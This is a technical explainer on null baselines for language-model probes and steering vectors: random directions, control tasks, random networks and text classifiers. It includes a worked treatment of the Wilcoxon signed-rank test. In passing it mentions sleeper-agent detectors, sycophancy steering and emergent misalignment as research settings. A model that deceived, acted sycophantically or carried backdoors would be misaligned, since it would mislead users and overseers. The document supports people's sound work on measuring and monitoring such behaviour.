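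Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a probe that learns a task and one that finds the answer in the activations. If a probe can predict the label from the activation, they argue, the activation contains that information, and a more powerful probe simply gives a better estimate of how much. They prefer to compare the activation R with a reduced version c(R), such as the bare identity of the word:

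gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)),

where T is the label and I(T; R) is the mutual information, the amount that R reveals about T. For part-of-speech tags, the language model BERT had a higher estimate than the control in only five of 11 languages.

There are other doubts about selectivity. The prompting-based probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, although the other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, so memorising labels increases the number of bits.

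The idea is still in use, sometimes in altered form. Barez and colleagues describe a control task simply as random labels on inputs, which makes it hard to distinguish from ordinary shuffling. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to a specific confounder. Its probes predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve a task directly. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but breaks any other link. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on the Llama model and 0.263 on the Qwen model. A researcher worried about length could similarly shuffle truth labels only among statements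 of the same length.

### Random directions that resemble the data

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, compared three ways of drawing random directions. They steered Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, away from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Their steering vector was the average difference between paired activations, one with the desired behaviour and one without. They compared it with 320 directions of each kind:

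- **Uniform:** a uniformly random direction.
- **Top principal components:** a random combination of the eight directions in which the activations vary most.
- **Sign-randomised:** the same average of pair differences, after a coin toss for each pair decides whether to reverse it.

If dᵢ is the difference within pair i and εᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, a sign-randomised vector is

v = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ.

This keeps the examples and the recipe and removes only the consistent labelling, so Luo and colleagues expected it to be the toughest of the three. Because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, the researchers scaled each vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, measured by KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are).

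The real vector raised the behaviour score by an average of 4.23.

| Null family | 95th percentile of effects | Draws that beat the real vector | Standard deviation of cosine with it | Cosines of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Top eight components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

After correction for multiple tests, the real vector beat the first two families at the study's threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.009 for each), but not the sign-randomised family (p = 0.016). If the study had tested only uniform directions, the vector would have passed.

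The four sign-randomised draws that beat the real vector had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it, so they were close to being copies of it. Luo and colleagues call this alignment leakage and explain it with a short calculation. Let u be the steering vector scaled to length 1. The component of v along u is the average of εᵢ(dᵢ·u), which has a typical size of rms(dᵢ·u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The length of v is about rms(|dᵢ|)/√n. Dividing one by the other cancels √n, so the typical cosine is

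A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(|dᵢ|).

Here A was 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. A is large when the pair differences lie mostly along one line, because reversing some of them doesn't move them off that line. Collecting more pairs does not necessarily make A smaller. Across 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, the simulated spread of the cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. By comparison, A would be only about 0.07 with 400 pairs if the activations varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions, as in the first worked case.

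Leakage does not invalidate the p-value of 0.016, because the test's validity depends on whether each pair difference is equally likely to point either way under the null. But leakage changes how to read the failure, since the steering vector had to stand out from directions that included near copies of itself. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the cosines with the p-value.

Directions with a cosine near 0 to the steering vector averaged 29% of the full effect, and those near 0.30 averaged 73%. Beating uniformly random directions therefore shows only that the vector is better than nearly perpendicular ones, not that it is uniquely good. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, but a similar point holds for AUROC. In the equal-variance case, a probe that scores 0.82 is about 71 degrees from the best direction, and it would still beat all 1,000 random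 directions.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found no such difficulty with structured nulls. Its steering vectors had an average effect of 0.124, while random vectors of equal length, vectors from shuffled labels and vectors with a matched effect on unrelated prompts all averaged close to zero. The shuffled-label average may mean little, however, because a vector and its opposite are equally likely and may have opposite effects that cancel out. The spread of the effects would be more informative, but 20 draws per null estimate it only roughly.

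### Randomly initialised networks

All of these controls keep the trained network. To claim that training produced the separation between true and false statements, a researcher needs a control that replaces the network.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained transformers with transformers with random weights. To make the random networks, they redrew all the weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, redrew everything except the embeddings, or used a copy of the model from before its first training step. They then trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features, on the trained and random networks. In many settings, the features from both got similar interpretability scores. One explanation they consider is that random layers largely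 preserve the structure of their input, such as the consistent embedding of a given word. When they replaced the embeddings with fresh noise at every token, the scores dropped to near chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a significance test. The test trains the same kind of probe on many randomised networks and ranks the real network's result among theirs. The paper reports three experiments, each with 100 randomised networks. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

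The first used linear probes on BERT's average activation over each sentence to classify sentiment in 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a large margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the reinitialised networks. A plausible reason is that words such as "awful" reveal much of the sentiment, and a random network still preserves information about which words were present. The result doesn't prove that training adds nothing, and the trained model's advantage tended to grow in the later layers.

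The second experiment used probes to identify parts of speech in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

In the third, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45, far above chance. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than this random baseline, and by the final layers the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above it. So training added spatial structure in the later layers, but much of what a probe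 could find was already in the embeddings.

A random-direction baseline would probably not reveal any of this. The sentiment probes on reinitialised BERT had learned a real difference between the sentences, so they would presumably have beaten most random directions in the same network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating the activations as a null. For a fixed linear probe, this is equivalent to the random-direction baseline, because rotating every activation has the same effect on the scores as rotating the probe the opposite way. If the researcher refits the probe after the rotation, the comparison is uninformative, because logistic regression with the usual squared penalty gets exactly the same score as before.

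### Text-only classifiers

The direct way to test for surface features is to train a classifier on the text alone. A common choice is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are word counts with less weight on words that appear in most texts.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Its best probe classified emotions with 63.6% accuracy, 53 points above a probe trained on shuffled labels (10.6%), which itself scored close to chance (10.0%). But a TF-IDF classifier scored 54.6% and a probe on the input embeddings scored 54.5%, so the deeper layer added only about nine points.

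The gap between probes and word-based classifiers varies a lot by concept. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), TF-IDF came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probes' AUROC for a Gemma model and within 0.03 to 0.08 for a Llama model. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 for its activation-based method and 0.83 for TF-IDF, because word counts miss negation and sarcasm. The probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) did significantly better than a word-statistics classifier on the evaluation datasets.

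*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) responds to a published criticism that simple counts of short word sequences detect malicious prompts about as well as probes do. Its probes instead predict when a safety classifier has made a mistake. They caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had missed, depending on the classifier and dataset. A text-only version caught between 7% and 56%, trailing the probes by at least 21.6 percentage points in all six comparisons.

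Any probe looks good next to a weak text classifier, so it helps to try several classifiers. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses four baselines: character sequences, word sequences, 14 surface statistics such as text length, and the average input embedding. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) includes a baseline that uses only the number of characters, which tests the worry about length. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats the strongest baseline, and reports the margin.

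The network computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain more information about the label than the text does, as Pimentel and colleagues prove. An ideal text classifier would therefore do at least as well as any probe. When a probe beats a word-count classifier, the network has made the information easier to extract. A probe that only ties may still be detecting something deeper than word counts, since two classifiers can get the same items right for different reasons.

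Jalal-Kamali used a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, as an intermediate baseline. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on this model, which had not written any of the responses, compared with 0.87 on the 70B model. Ambiguous prompts invite clarifying questions, and even a small model can represent that ambiguity. Jalal-Kamali notes that some of the remaining gap could come from the larger model representing the prompts in more detail.

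### Random directions in interventions

When a researcher intervenes on a direction to test whether the model uses it, repeating the intervention with a random direction helps separate the effect of the tested direction from the effect of disturbing the network at all.

The learned directions in *CogBias* (2026) failed this comparison. Steering with them reduced cognitive biases in model outputs, but so did steering with 100 random directions of the same length, and the difference was not significant in any of eight combinations of direction and model. Where the difference was largest, the learned direction lowered the bias score by 0.116 and the random ones lowered it by 0.087 on average (p = 0.187). The reduction may therefore have come mostly from disrupting the activations.

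One random direction is not enough as a baseline, because it may have an effect of its own. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered stories towards or away from social events, and a single random direction lowered the rate of such events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength. Compared with the random direction at the same strength, the probe direction still raised the rate by 23.7 points when pushed one way and lowered it by 17.8 points when pushed the other.

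Jalal-Kamali also removed the direction associated with clarifying questions from every layer of the 70B model. The number of test prompts on which the model asked for clarification fell from 21 of 50 to 9, and from 23 of 50 to 5 when the training and test halves were swapped. Removing a random direction instead gave counts of 19 and 23. This did change the wording of most responses, but a random direction carries only about 1/8,192 of the activations' squared length on average, and the fitted direction may carry far more. A fairer control would remove a direction that carries a similar share.

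### Which null for which claim

| Null | What the comparison tests | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, in training and test sets | Whether the labels have any relation to the activations | Readability |
| Control task | Whether memorised regularities could explain the score | Readability |
| Text-only classifier | Whether the concept is easier to read from activations than from surface features | Readability |
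| Randomly initialised network | Whether training made the concept easier to read | Readability |
| Uniform random direction | Whether an arbitrary direction does as well | Direction |
| Top principal components | Whether other high-variance directions do as well | Direction |
| Sign-randomised pair differences | Whether the same recipe does as well without consistent labels | Direction |
| Random direction in an intervention | Whether any similar disturbance has the same effect | Use |

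A uniform random direction is the right null when the main concern is that almost any direction would perform about as well as the probe's. This was the concern with CCS on easy datasets and with the detectors for sleeper agents. A probe that doesn't beat random directions may still classify the concept accurately, but the researcher has no reason to single out its direction.

If a researcher claims that the probe direction w is the truth direction, beating uniformly random directions is only a minimum check. She also needs to compare w with high-variance and sign-randomised directions, report their cosines to w, and use controls that rule out length and wording as explanations. Even then, several quite different directions may separate true from false statements equally well.

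Comparing held-out scores is not enough to show that the model uses the direction, whichever null the researcher chooses. To show this, the researcher has to add or remove the direction and compare the effect with that of many random directions, matched for how much they disturb the model.

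## How the paired one-sided Wilcoxon test works

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test needs two comparable numbers for each test point, one for the probe direction and one for the random direction. The researcher subtracts one from the other, ranks the differences by absolute size, and checks whether the ranks of the differences that favour the probe add up to more than chance would explain.

### What can be paired

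Raw projections can't be compared across directions. Doubling w doubles every score s(x) without changing how well the probe separates true statements from false ones, and replacing w with −w flips the sign of every score. So a score of 14 along the probe direction and 0.3 along a random one don't show which direction classifies the statement better.

AUROC can be compared between directions, but a single statement has no AUROC. For each true statement, the researcher could compute the share of false statements that it outscores, and these shares average to the AUROC. But every share depends on the same 100 false statements, so the shares are not independent observations.

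Log loss avoids both problems, as long as the researcher first converts each direction's scores to probabilities with a fitted slope and offset, as described earlier. The slope removes the arbitrary scale and sign. The paired difference for statement i is then

Dᵢ = (random direction's loss on i) − (probe's loss on i),

so a positive value favours the probe. If a statement is true and the random direction gives it a probability of 0.55 while the probe gives it 0.80, the losses are 0.598 and 0.223, and the difference is 0.375.

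The researcher should fit the slope and offset on training statements that were not used to learn the direction. Logistic regression can usually separate its own training statements perfectly, and the best-fitting slope on their scores is then infinite. The probe would give every held-out statement a probability close to 0 or 1, so each mistake would produce a very large loss. The researcher can instead learn the probe from 600 of the 800 training statements and use the other 200 to fit the slope and offset for both directions.

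The researcher can use squared error instead of log loss. It also gives one number per statement, (1 − p)², where p is the probability assigned to the correct label. Switching losses can change the order of the differences and therefore the p-value, so the researcher should choose the loss before looking at the test results.

### When the random direction is at chance

If a random direction's scores are unrelated to the labels, the best slope is 0. On balanced data the best offset is also 0, so every statement gets a probability of 0.5 and a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. In practice the fitted slope is never exactly 0. In the earlier equal-variance case, with 200 fitting statements, the random direction's loss typically differs from 0.693 by about 0.08.

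A paired test against the near-chance random probes of Heidari and colleagues would come close to this situation. The difference becomes

Dᵢ ≈ 0.693 − (probe's loss on i),

which is positive when the probe gives the correct label a probability above 0.5. The test then compares the probe with a constant, and a coin would have served just as well as the random direction. A small p-value adds little to the finding that the probe beats chance. The comparison is more demanding where random directions separate the classes well, as they often did in Yen's experiment.

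A constant baseline also makes the differences lopsided. The difference on a statement is at most 0.693, when the probe gives the correct label a probability of 1, but it has no lower limit. For example, a probability of 0.01 on the correct label gives a difference of −3.91.

On unbalanced data, the loss of a direction at chance depends on whether the statement is true or false. If 10% of the statements are true, the direction gives each statement a probability of 0.1 of being true. Its loss is then 2.303 on true statements and 0.105 on false ones, with an average of 0.325 over all statements.

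### The calculation

Suppose there are only eight held-out statements and the random direction does not perform at chance. The last column ranks the differences by absolute size, from 1 (smallest) to 8 (largest).

| Statement | Random direction's loss | Probe's loss | Difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.55 | −0.05 | 1 |
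| 4 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 6 |
| 5 | 2.10 | 1.88 | 0.22 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.55 | −0.15 | 4 |
| 7 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 8 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 2.92 | 0.08 | 2 |

The researcher adds up the ranks of the positive differences and those of the negative ones separately:

W⁺ = 7 + 3 + 6 + 5 + 8 + 2 = 31,

W⁻ = 1 + 4 = 5.

The two rank sums always add up to n(n + 1)/2, which is 36 here, so either one is enough to run the test. If the probe had no advantage, each sum would be around 18.

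To get a p-value, she keeps the eight sizes fixed and treats each sign as a fair coin toss. This gives 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns of signs. The observed W⁻ is 5, so she counts the patterns in which the negative ranks add up to 5 or less. The negative ranks could be:

- none at all (a sum of 0)
- 1
- 2
- 3, or 1 and 2
- 4, or 1 and 3
- 5, or 1 and 4, or 2 and 3

That makes ten patterns, so the exact one-sided p-value is 10/256 = 0.039.

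Listing every pattern soon becomes impossible, but a recursion does the same job. If c(n, w) is the number of patterns of n signs whose negative ranks sum to w, then

c(n, w) = c(n − 1, w) + c(n − 1, w − n),

because the largest rank, n, is either positive or negative.

For large samples, a normal approximation is enough. Under the null, rank r adds either r or 0 to W⁺ with equal probability, so it contributes r/2 to the mean and r²/4 to the variance. Summing over all ranks gives

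mean = n(n + 1)/4,

variance = n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24.

With eight statements, the mean is 18 and the standard deviation is √51 = 7.14, so z = (31 − 18)/7.14 = 1.82 and the one-sided p-value is 0.034. Moving W⁺ half a unit towards the mean, to correct for it taking only whole values, gives 0.040, which is closer to the exact answer. With all 200 statements, the mean is 10,050 and the standard deviation is about 820, so the probe needs a W⁺ of about 11,400, or 57% of the total, to reach a one-sided p-value of 0.05.

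The smallest possible p-value is 1/2ⁿ, which occurs when every difference is positive. A one-sided test at 0.05 therefore needs at least five test points, and one at 0.01 needs at least seven. This limit is a problem for studies that compare a few training runs instead of many test items. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) uses exact signed-rank tests on seven pairs of runs with matched random seeds. Even if all seven differences are positive, the one-sided p-value is 1/128 ≈ 0.008. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, would raise that to 0.19 for the paper's family of 24 comparisons.

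### Zeros and ties

The exact calculation requires every difference to be nonzero and no two to have the same absolute value. Differences in log loss between two directions are rarely zero or tied, but differences in rounded losses or accuracy scores often are.

Differences of equal size each get the average of the ranks they would have occupied. If the two smallest differences were both 0.05 in size, each would get rank 1.5. Differences of zero favour neither direction, and there are several ways to handle them. By default, SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, drops the zeros before ranking. It also offers Pratt's method, which ranks the zeros with the other differences but leaves their ranks out of the sums. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, splits the ranks of the zeros evenly between W⁺ and W⁻. In Demšar's example, two versions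 of a decision-tree program have equal AUROCs on two of 14 datasets. Splitting those zeros gives rank sums of 93 and 12 and a z of 2.54, while dropping them would give a z of 2.55.

When zeros are dropped from a small sample, lowering every difference can reduce the p-value, even though it should weaken the evidence for a positive effect. Suppose the 13 differences are 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17 and −18. Without the zero, the one-sided p-value is 70/4,096 = 0.017. Subtracting 0.5 from every difference reduces the p-value to 109/8,192 = 0.013, because the former zero returns to the sample as the smallest negative difference and raises every other rank by 1.

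Software can also fail to detect ties. In a four-pair example from SciPy's documentation, three of the differences should all be 0.05 in size, but rounding errors in the subtraction make them differ around the seventeenth decimal place. They therefore get different ranks, and the p-value changes from 0.50 to 0.5625. The documentation recommends computing the differences before running the test and rounding them where necessary. SciPy uses exact p-values for up to 50 differences, or up to 13 if there are zeros or ties, and the normal approximation beyond that.

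### The null hypothesis and the one-sided alternative

The null hypothesis is that the paired differences are symmetric about zero, so a difference of any size is as likely to be positive as negative (for example, +0.3 is as likely as −0.3). This symmetry justifies treating the signs as fair coin tosses. The signs must also be independent of one another, which depends on how the researcher collected the statements.

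The paired differences are symmetric around zero if the two losses are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the labels "probe" and "random direction" would not change their joint distribution. Exchangeability is a stronger condition than equal average losses. The probe and a random direction can have the same average loss but asymmetric differences, for example if the probe is slightly better on most statements and much worse on a few.

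The null hypothesis also takes both directions as fixed. Suppose the "probe" were a second random direction in a model where one dominant coordinate has the class gap. One of the two directions would almost certainly separate the classes better, and with enough statements the test would detect the difference. A small p-value against a single random direction therefore doesn't show that the probe would beat most other random directions. The researcher needs to compare the probe with many random directions to show that.

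The one-sided alternative is that the differences tend to be larger than they would be under a distribution symmetric about zero. In SciPy, the researcher passes in the differences and sets `alternative="greater"`. Each difference is the random direction's loss minus the probe's, and reversing the order would change the p-value from 0.039 to 0.973.

She also has to choose the alternative hypothesis before she sees the results. If she waits to see which direction did better and then tests whether that one is better, she has two chances of a false positive, and a test at the 5% level becomes one at the 10% level. She might be tempted to do this with the eight statements, because their two-sided p-value is 20/256 = 0.078 and the result is significant at 0.05 only with a one-sided test.

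### Right-or-wrong outcomes

Suppose that the researcher records only whether each direction classified a statement correctly. The difference is 1 if only the probe was right, −1 if only the random direction was right and 0 if they were both right or both wrong. After she drops the zeros, the m remaining differences all have the same size and share the average rank (m + 1)/2. So

W⁺ = (m + 1)/2 × (number of statements on which only the probe was right),

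and the signed-rank test reduces to a sign test, which just counts wins and losses. For right-or-wrong outcomes, statisticians call this McNemar's test.

If the truth probe's scores are normal with equal variances, an AUROC of 0.82 corresponds to an accuracy of about 74%, or 148 of the 200 statements. A random direction at chance gets about 100 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, only the probe is right on about 74 statements and only the random direction on about 26. The sign test gives z = (74 − 50)/5 = 4.8. The signed-rank test gives the same value if the software adjusts the variance for ties. Without that adjustment, z would be 4.2.

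Averaging repeated runs makes the sizes of the differences informative again. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), which compares versions of a coding agent task by task, ran every task with three random seeds. A version's score on a task is the share of runs that succeeded, which can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. McNemar's test requires binary scores, so the paper uses the signed-rank test instead. The differences can have only three nonzero sizes, so there are still many ties.

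Probes and random directions are both deterministic, so averaging repeated scores of the same activation would change nothing. Log loss is the simpler way to keep the information that right-or-wrong scoring discards.

### Other tests for the same comparison

The sign test does not use the sizes of the differences. The probe had the lower loss on six of the eight statements, so the sign test's p-value is the probability of at least six heads in eight fair coin tosses, which is (28 + 8 + 1)/256 = 37/256 = 0.145. The signed-rank p-value is lower, at 0.039, because the probe's loss was higher by only a fairly small margin on the other two statements.

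The sign test can give a smaller p-value than the signed-rank test when the differences that go against the hypothesis are large. SciPy's documentation has an example with data from Wilcoxon (1992), *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods*, a reprint of the 1945 paper that introduced the signed-rank test. The data are the differences in height within 15 pairs of corn plants, one cross-fertilised and one self-fertilised. The cross-fertilised plant was taller in 13 pairs, so a one-sided sign test gives p = 0.004. The signed-rank test gives p = 0.021 because the other two differences are among the larger ones, ranking 10th and 14th of 15 from the smallest.

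A sign-flip permutation test also treats the signs as fair coin tosses, but it adds up the differences instead of their ranks. In the example, the absolute values of the two negative differences add up to 0.20. Nine of the 256 sign patterns give a total of 0.20 or less, so p = 9/256 = 0.035. Urbano (2026) writes in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* that Wilcoxon aimed to simplify calculations before computers, not to protect against non-normal data.

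The paired t-test divides the mean difference by its estimated standard error. For the eight statements, the mean is 0.191 and the standard error is 0.088, so t = 2.18 with seven degrees of freedom and the one-sided p-value is 0.033. *GraphNetz* (2026), a toolkit for benchmarking graph neural networks, used both the t-test and the signed-rank test in 18 comparisons with ten seeds each. After correction for multiple testing, the same ten comparisons were significant under both tests. *GraphNetz* recommends the signed-rank test as the default for small samples, but with five seeds its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. The t-test has no such minimum, but with so few pairs it relies heavily on the differences being close to normally distributed.

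The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, also called the Mann–Whitney test, is for unpaired data. It ranks all 16 losses together and ignores which ones belong to the same statement. The probe's losses then have a rank sum of 62, compared with 68 expected by chance, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.29. The losses range from 0.10 to 3.00 because some statements are much harder than others for both directions, and this variation hides the probe's fairly consistent advantage. Subtracting within pairs removes it:

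Var(D) = Var(random loss) + Var(probe loss) − 2 Cov(random loss, probe loss).

If both losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 and their correlation is 0.9, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.71 if the losses were uncorrelated. But if the random direction performs at chance, its loss is nearly constant and the covariance is close to 0, so pairing helps very little.

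| Test | Information used | One-sided p for the eight statements |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | Signs | 0.145 |
| Signed-rank test | Signs and ranks of sizes | 0.039 |
| Sign-flip test | Signs and sizes | 0.035 |
| Paired t-test | Mean and standard deviation | 0.033 |
| Rank-sum test | Ranks of all losses, ignoring pairs | 0.29 |

The researcher should not pick the test with the lowest p-value from such a table. Which test is most sensitive depends on the distribution of the differences. If they are normal and the sample is large, the signed-rank test needs about 105 test points to match a t-test with 100, and the sign test needs about 157. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the sign test is the most sensitive. It needs half as many points as the t-test and three quarters as many as the signed-rank test.

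### When the differences are not symmetric

Suppose that the random direction is at chance and that there are 100 test statements. On 90 of them, the probe gives the correct label a probability of about 0.505, so the differences are close to +0.01. On the other ten, it gives the correct label only about 0.18, and the differences are close to −1. The mean difference is

(90 × 0.01 − 10 × 1)/100 = −0.091,

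so the probe has a higher average loss than a coin.

The signed-rank test strongly favours the probe anyway. The 90 small positive differences have ranks 1 to 90, which add up to 4,095. The ten large negative ones have ranks 91 to 100, which add up to 955. Under the null, W⁺ has a mean of 2,525 and a standard deviation of 290.8, so

z = (4,095 − 2,525)/290.8 = 5.4,

and the one-sided p-value is about 3 in 100 million. The result would be the same if the ten negative differences were −100 instead of −1, because they already have the highest ranks.

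A paired t-test on the same differences gives t = −3.0, in favour of the random direction, and the sign-flip test gives a similar result, with z about −2.9. The signed-rank test was calculated correctly, and its null is false because the differences are not symmetric about zero. But it would be wrong to conclude from this test that the probe has a lower average loss.

Urbano measured how often this kind of error occurs in simulations where the true mean difference is zero. At a nominal error rate of 5%, the tests produced these false-positive rates for one asymmetric distribution:

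| Number of pairs | Signed-rank test | Paired t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.7% | 5.6% |
| 500 | 62.9% | 5.2% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 5.0% |

The signed-rank test gets worse here with more data because it becomes better at detecting the asymmetry. The t-test improves because the mean of a large sample is close to normally distributed even when the individual differences aren't. Heavy tails without asymmetry did little harm to either test at 50 pairs or more.

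To see whether such asymmetry occurs in practice, Urbano examined 53,703 comparisons between search systems. Roughly a quarter had a skewness above 1 in absolute value. In simulations with a skewness of 1, the signed-rank test had a false-positive rate of 9.2% with 50 pairs and 45.2% with 500. Urbano concludes that researchers should stop using the test to evaluate search systems. Earlier simulations by other researchers had found the test's error rate to be correct. Urbano suggests this is because they drew both systems' scores from the same model, which makes the scores exchangeable and their differences symmetric.

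These rates may not carry over to probes, but log loss is a particular concern. When the random direction performs at chance, the differences cannot exceed 0.693 but have no lower limit, so confident mistakes produce a long negative tail. If the mean is zero, such a tail usually means that most differences are positive, which biases the signed-rank test in the probe's favour. Switching to squared error would not fix the problem in the example with 90 small gains and ten large losses, because the signs and ranks would stay the same and the probe's average squared error would still be 0.037 worse than chance.

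W⁺ equals the number of pairs of differences with a positive sum, counting each difference once with itself. In the example that favoured the probe, this was 4,095 of 5,050 pairs, or 81%. Without symmetry, the test is therefore not simply about the median, although Urbano describes it as formally a median test. Suppose that half of the differences are spread evenly between 0 and 0.01 and the other half evenly between −1 and 0. The median is 0, but 100 such differences would typically give a z of about −4.2.

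*The robusTest package* (Ammous, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2022) provides corrected versions of several classical tests, including ones for paired samples. The corrections generally estimate a statistic's standard deviation from the data instead of relying on an idealised null. Such a correction can make a p-value valid for testing whether the sum of two differences is more likely to be positive than negative, but it doesn't make the test a test of the mean.

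Another response is to test for symmetry first. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, says that strict use of the signed-rank test would require this, but that researchers skip it in practice, as the tutorial itself does. It adds that failing to reject symmetry does not prove the distribution is symmetric.

Demšar is more favourable to the signed-rank test and recommends it for comparing two classifiers across many datasets. One reason is that the t-test needs roughly normal differences unless there are about 30 or more datasets, and most studies have fewer. This matters much less with 200 test statements. The other reason is that a few extreme results should not decide the comparison, since researchers usually want a classifier that works well on as many problems as possible. The same aim can make sense for a probe, but it suits a monitor poorly if a few confident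 mistakes would do serious harm.

The researcher should therefore choose a test that matches her claim. If she claims that the probe has a lower average loss, she should use a paired t-test or a sign-flip test on the mean. If she claims that it does better on most statements, she should use the sign test. The signed-rank test suits a claim about a general shift in the probe's favour, and she should plot the differences to see whether a long tail on one side is affecting the result.

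## What counts as an independent test point

A small p-value from the signed-rank test applies only to the random direction the researcher drew. The p-value is also valid only if the test points are independent. If several come from the same prompt, it is usually too small.

### Two sources of chance

The comparison depends partly on luck, both in which 200 statements the researcher tested and in which random direction she drew. Adding statements averages out the first kind of luck but not the second, because an unusually bad direction will be just as bad on 20,000 statements as on 200.

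This is why a second random direction in the probe's place can also pass the test, as in the earlier example. Two fixed directions almost never have exactly the same average loss over all possible statements. Let τ be the standard deviation of this true difference across pairs of random directions, and let σ be the standard deviation of the paired differences from one statement to the next. With n statements, a z statistic for the mean difference has a variance of

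1 + nτ²/σ²

over repeated draws, when it should have a variance of 1. If τ is a tenth of σ, a test at the 5% level finds the second random direction "better" this often:

| Statements | Significant results |
|---|---|
| 50 | 9% |
| 200 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 36% |
| 20,000 | 45% |

The rate approaches 50% because the second direction really is better in half the pairs, and a large enough test will detect even a tiny advantage. The signed-rank test behaves much the same way.

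If all random directions perform close to chance, τ is small and the problem is mild at 200 statements. If the classes differ along a dominant coordinate, τ could be well above a tenth of σ.

### What one random direction can do

The story-steering experiment in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* shows how much a single random draw can matter. It used one random direction, perpendicular to the probe direction, as the control at all six steering strengths, with 100 stories per condition. That direction caused the drop of 6.6 percentage points in social events mentioned earlier (p = 0.007) and a drop of 7.8 points at the highest strength (p = 0.004).

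These p-values reflect only the variation among the 100 stories, so they don't show whether another random direction would have given the same result. The paper calls its single random direction a limited control that does not characterise arbitrary directions.

The choice of random direction also affected which results were significant. At half the lower of those two strengths, steering towards social events raised their share by 3.6 points over no steering, which was not significant (p = 0.15), but by 6.7 points over the random direction, which was (p = 0.006). The second increase was about three points larger because the random direction had lowered the share. A random direction that raised the share would have made the probe look worse. The main result is safer at the highest strength, where steering in the two directions moved the share by +33.9 and −24.9 points relative to the random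 direction, several times the random direction's own effect.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* has the same limitation. Removing a random subspace during fine-tuning left the rate of misaligned answers at 27.5%, compared with 27.7% when nothing was removed. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is narrow (0.92 to 1.07), but the paper notes that each of its random controls is a single draw, so the intervals cover variation among prompts and not among subspaces.

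### Ranking the probe among many directions

The most direct remedy is to draw many random directions and see where the probe ranks. The researcher scores the probe and B random directions on the same 200 statements, using AUROC or average log loss, and computes

p = (1 + number of random directions that do at least as well as the probe) / (B + 1).

This is the empirical rank p-value, which assumes exchangeability. If the probe were another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks, so with 20 random directions it would rank first 1 time in 21. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) gives the general result for exchangeable values and notes that the p-value remains valid when there are ties.

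The 1 in the numerator counts the probe itself. Without it, a probe that beat all 20 random directions would get a p-value of 0, and this would happen to 4.8% of probes that were no better than random. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* makes the same correction in its permutation tests because the observed arrangement is one the null could have produced. *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection* (2026) also makes this correction in its test of whether a set of pairwise comparisons supports a ranking, which samples only some of the possible sign patterns.

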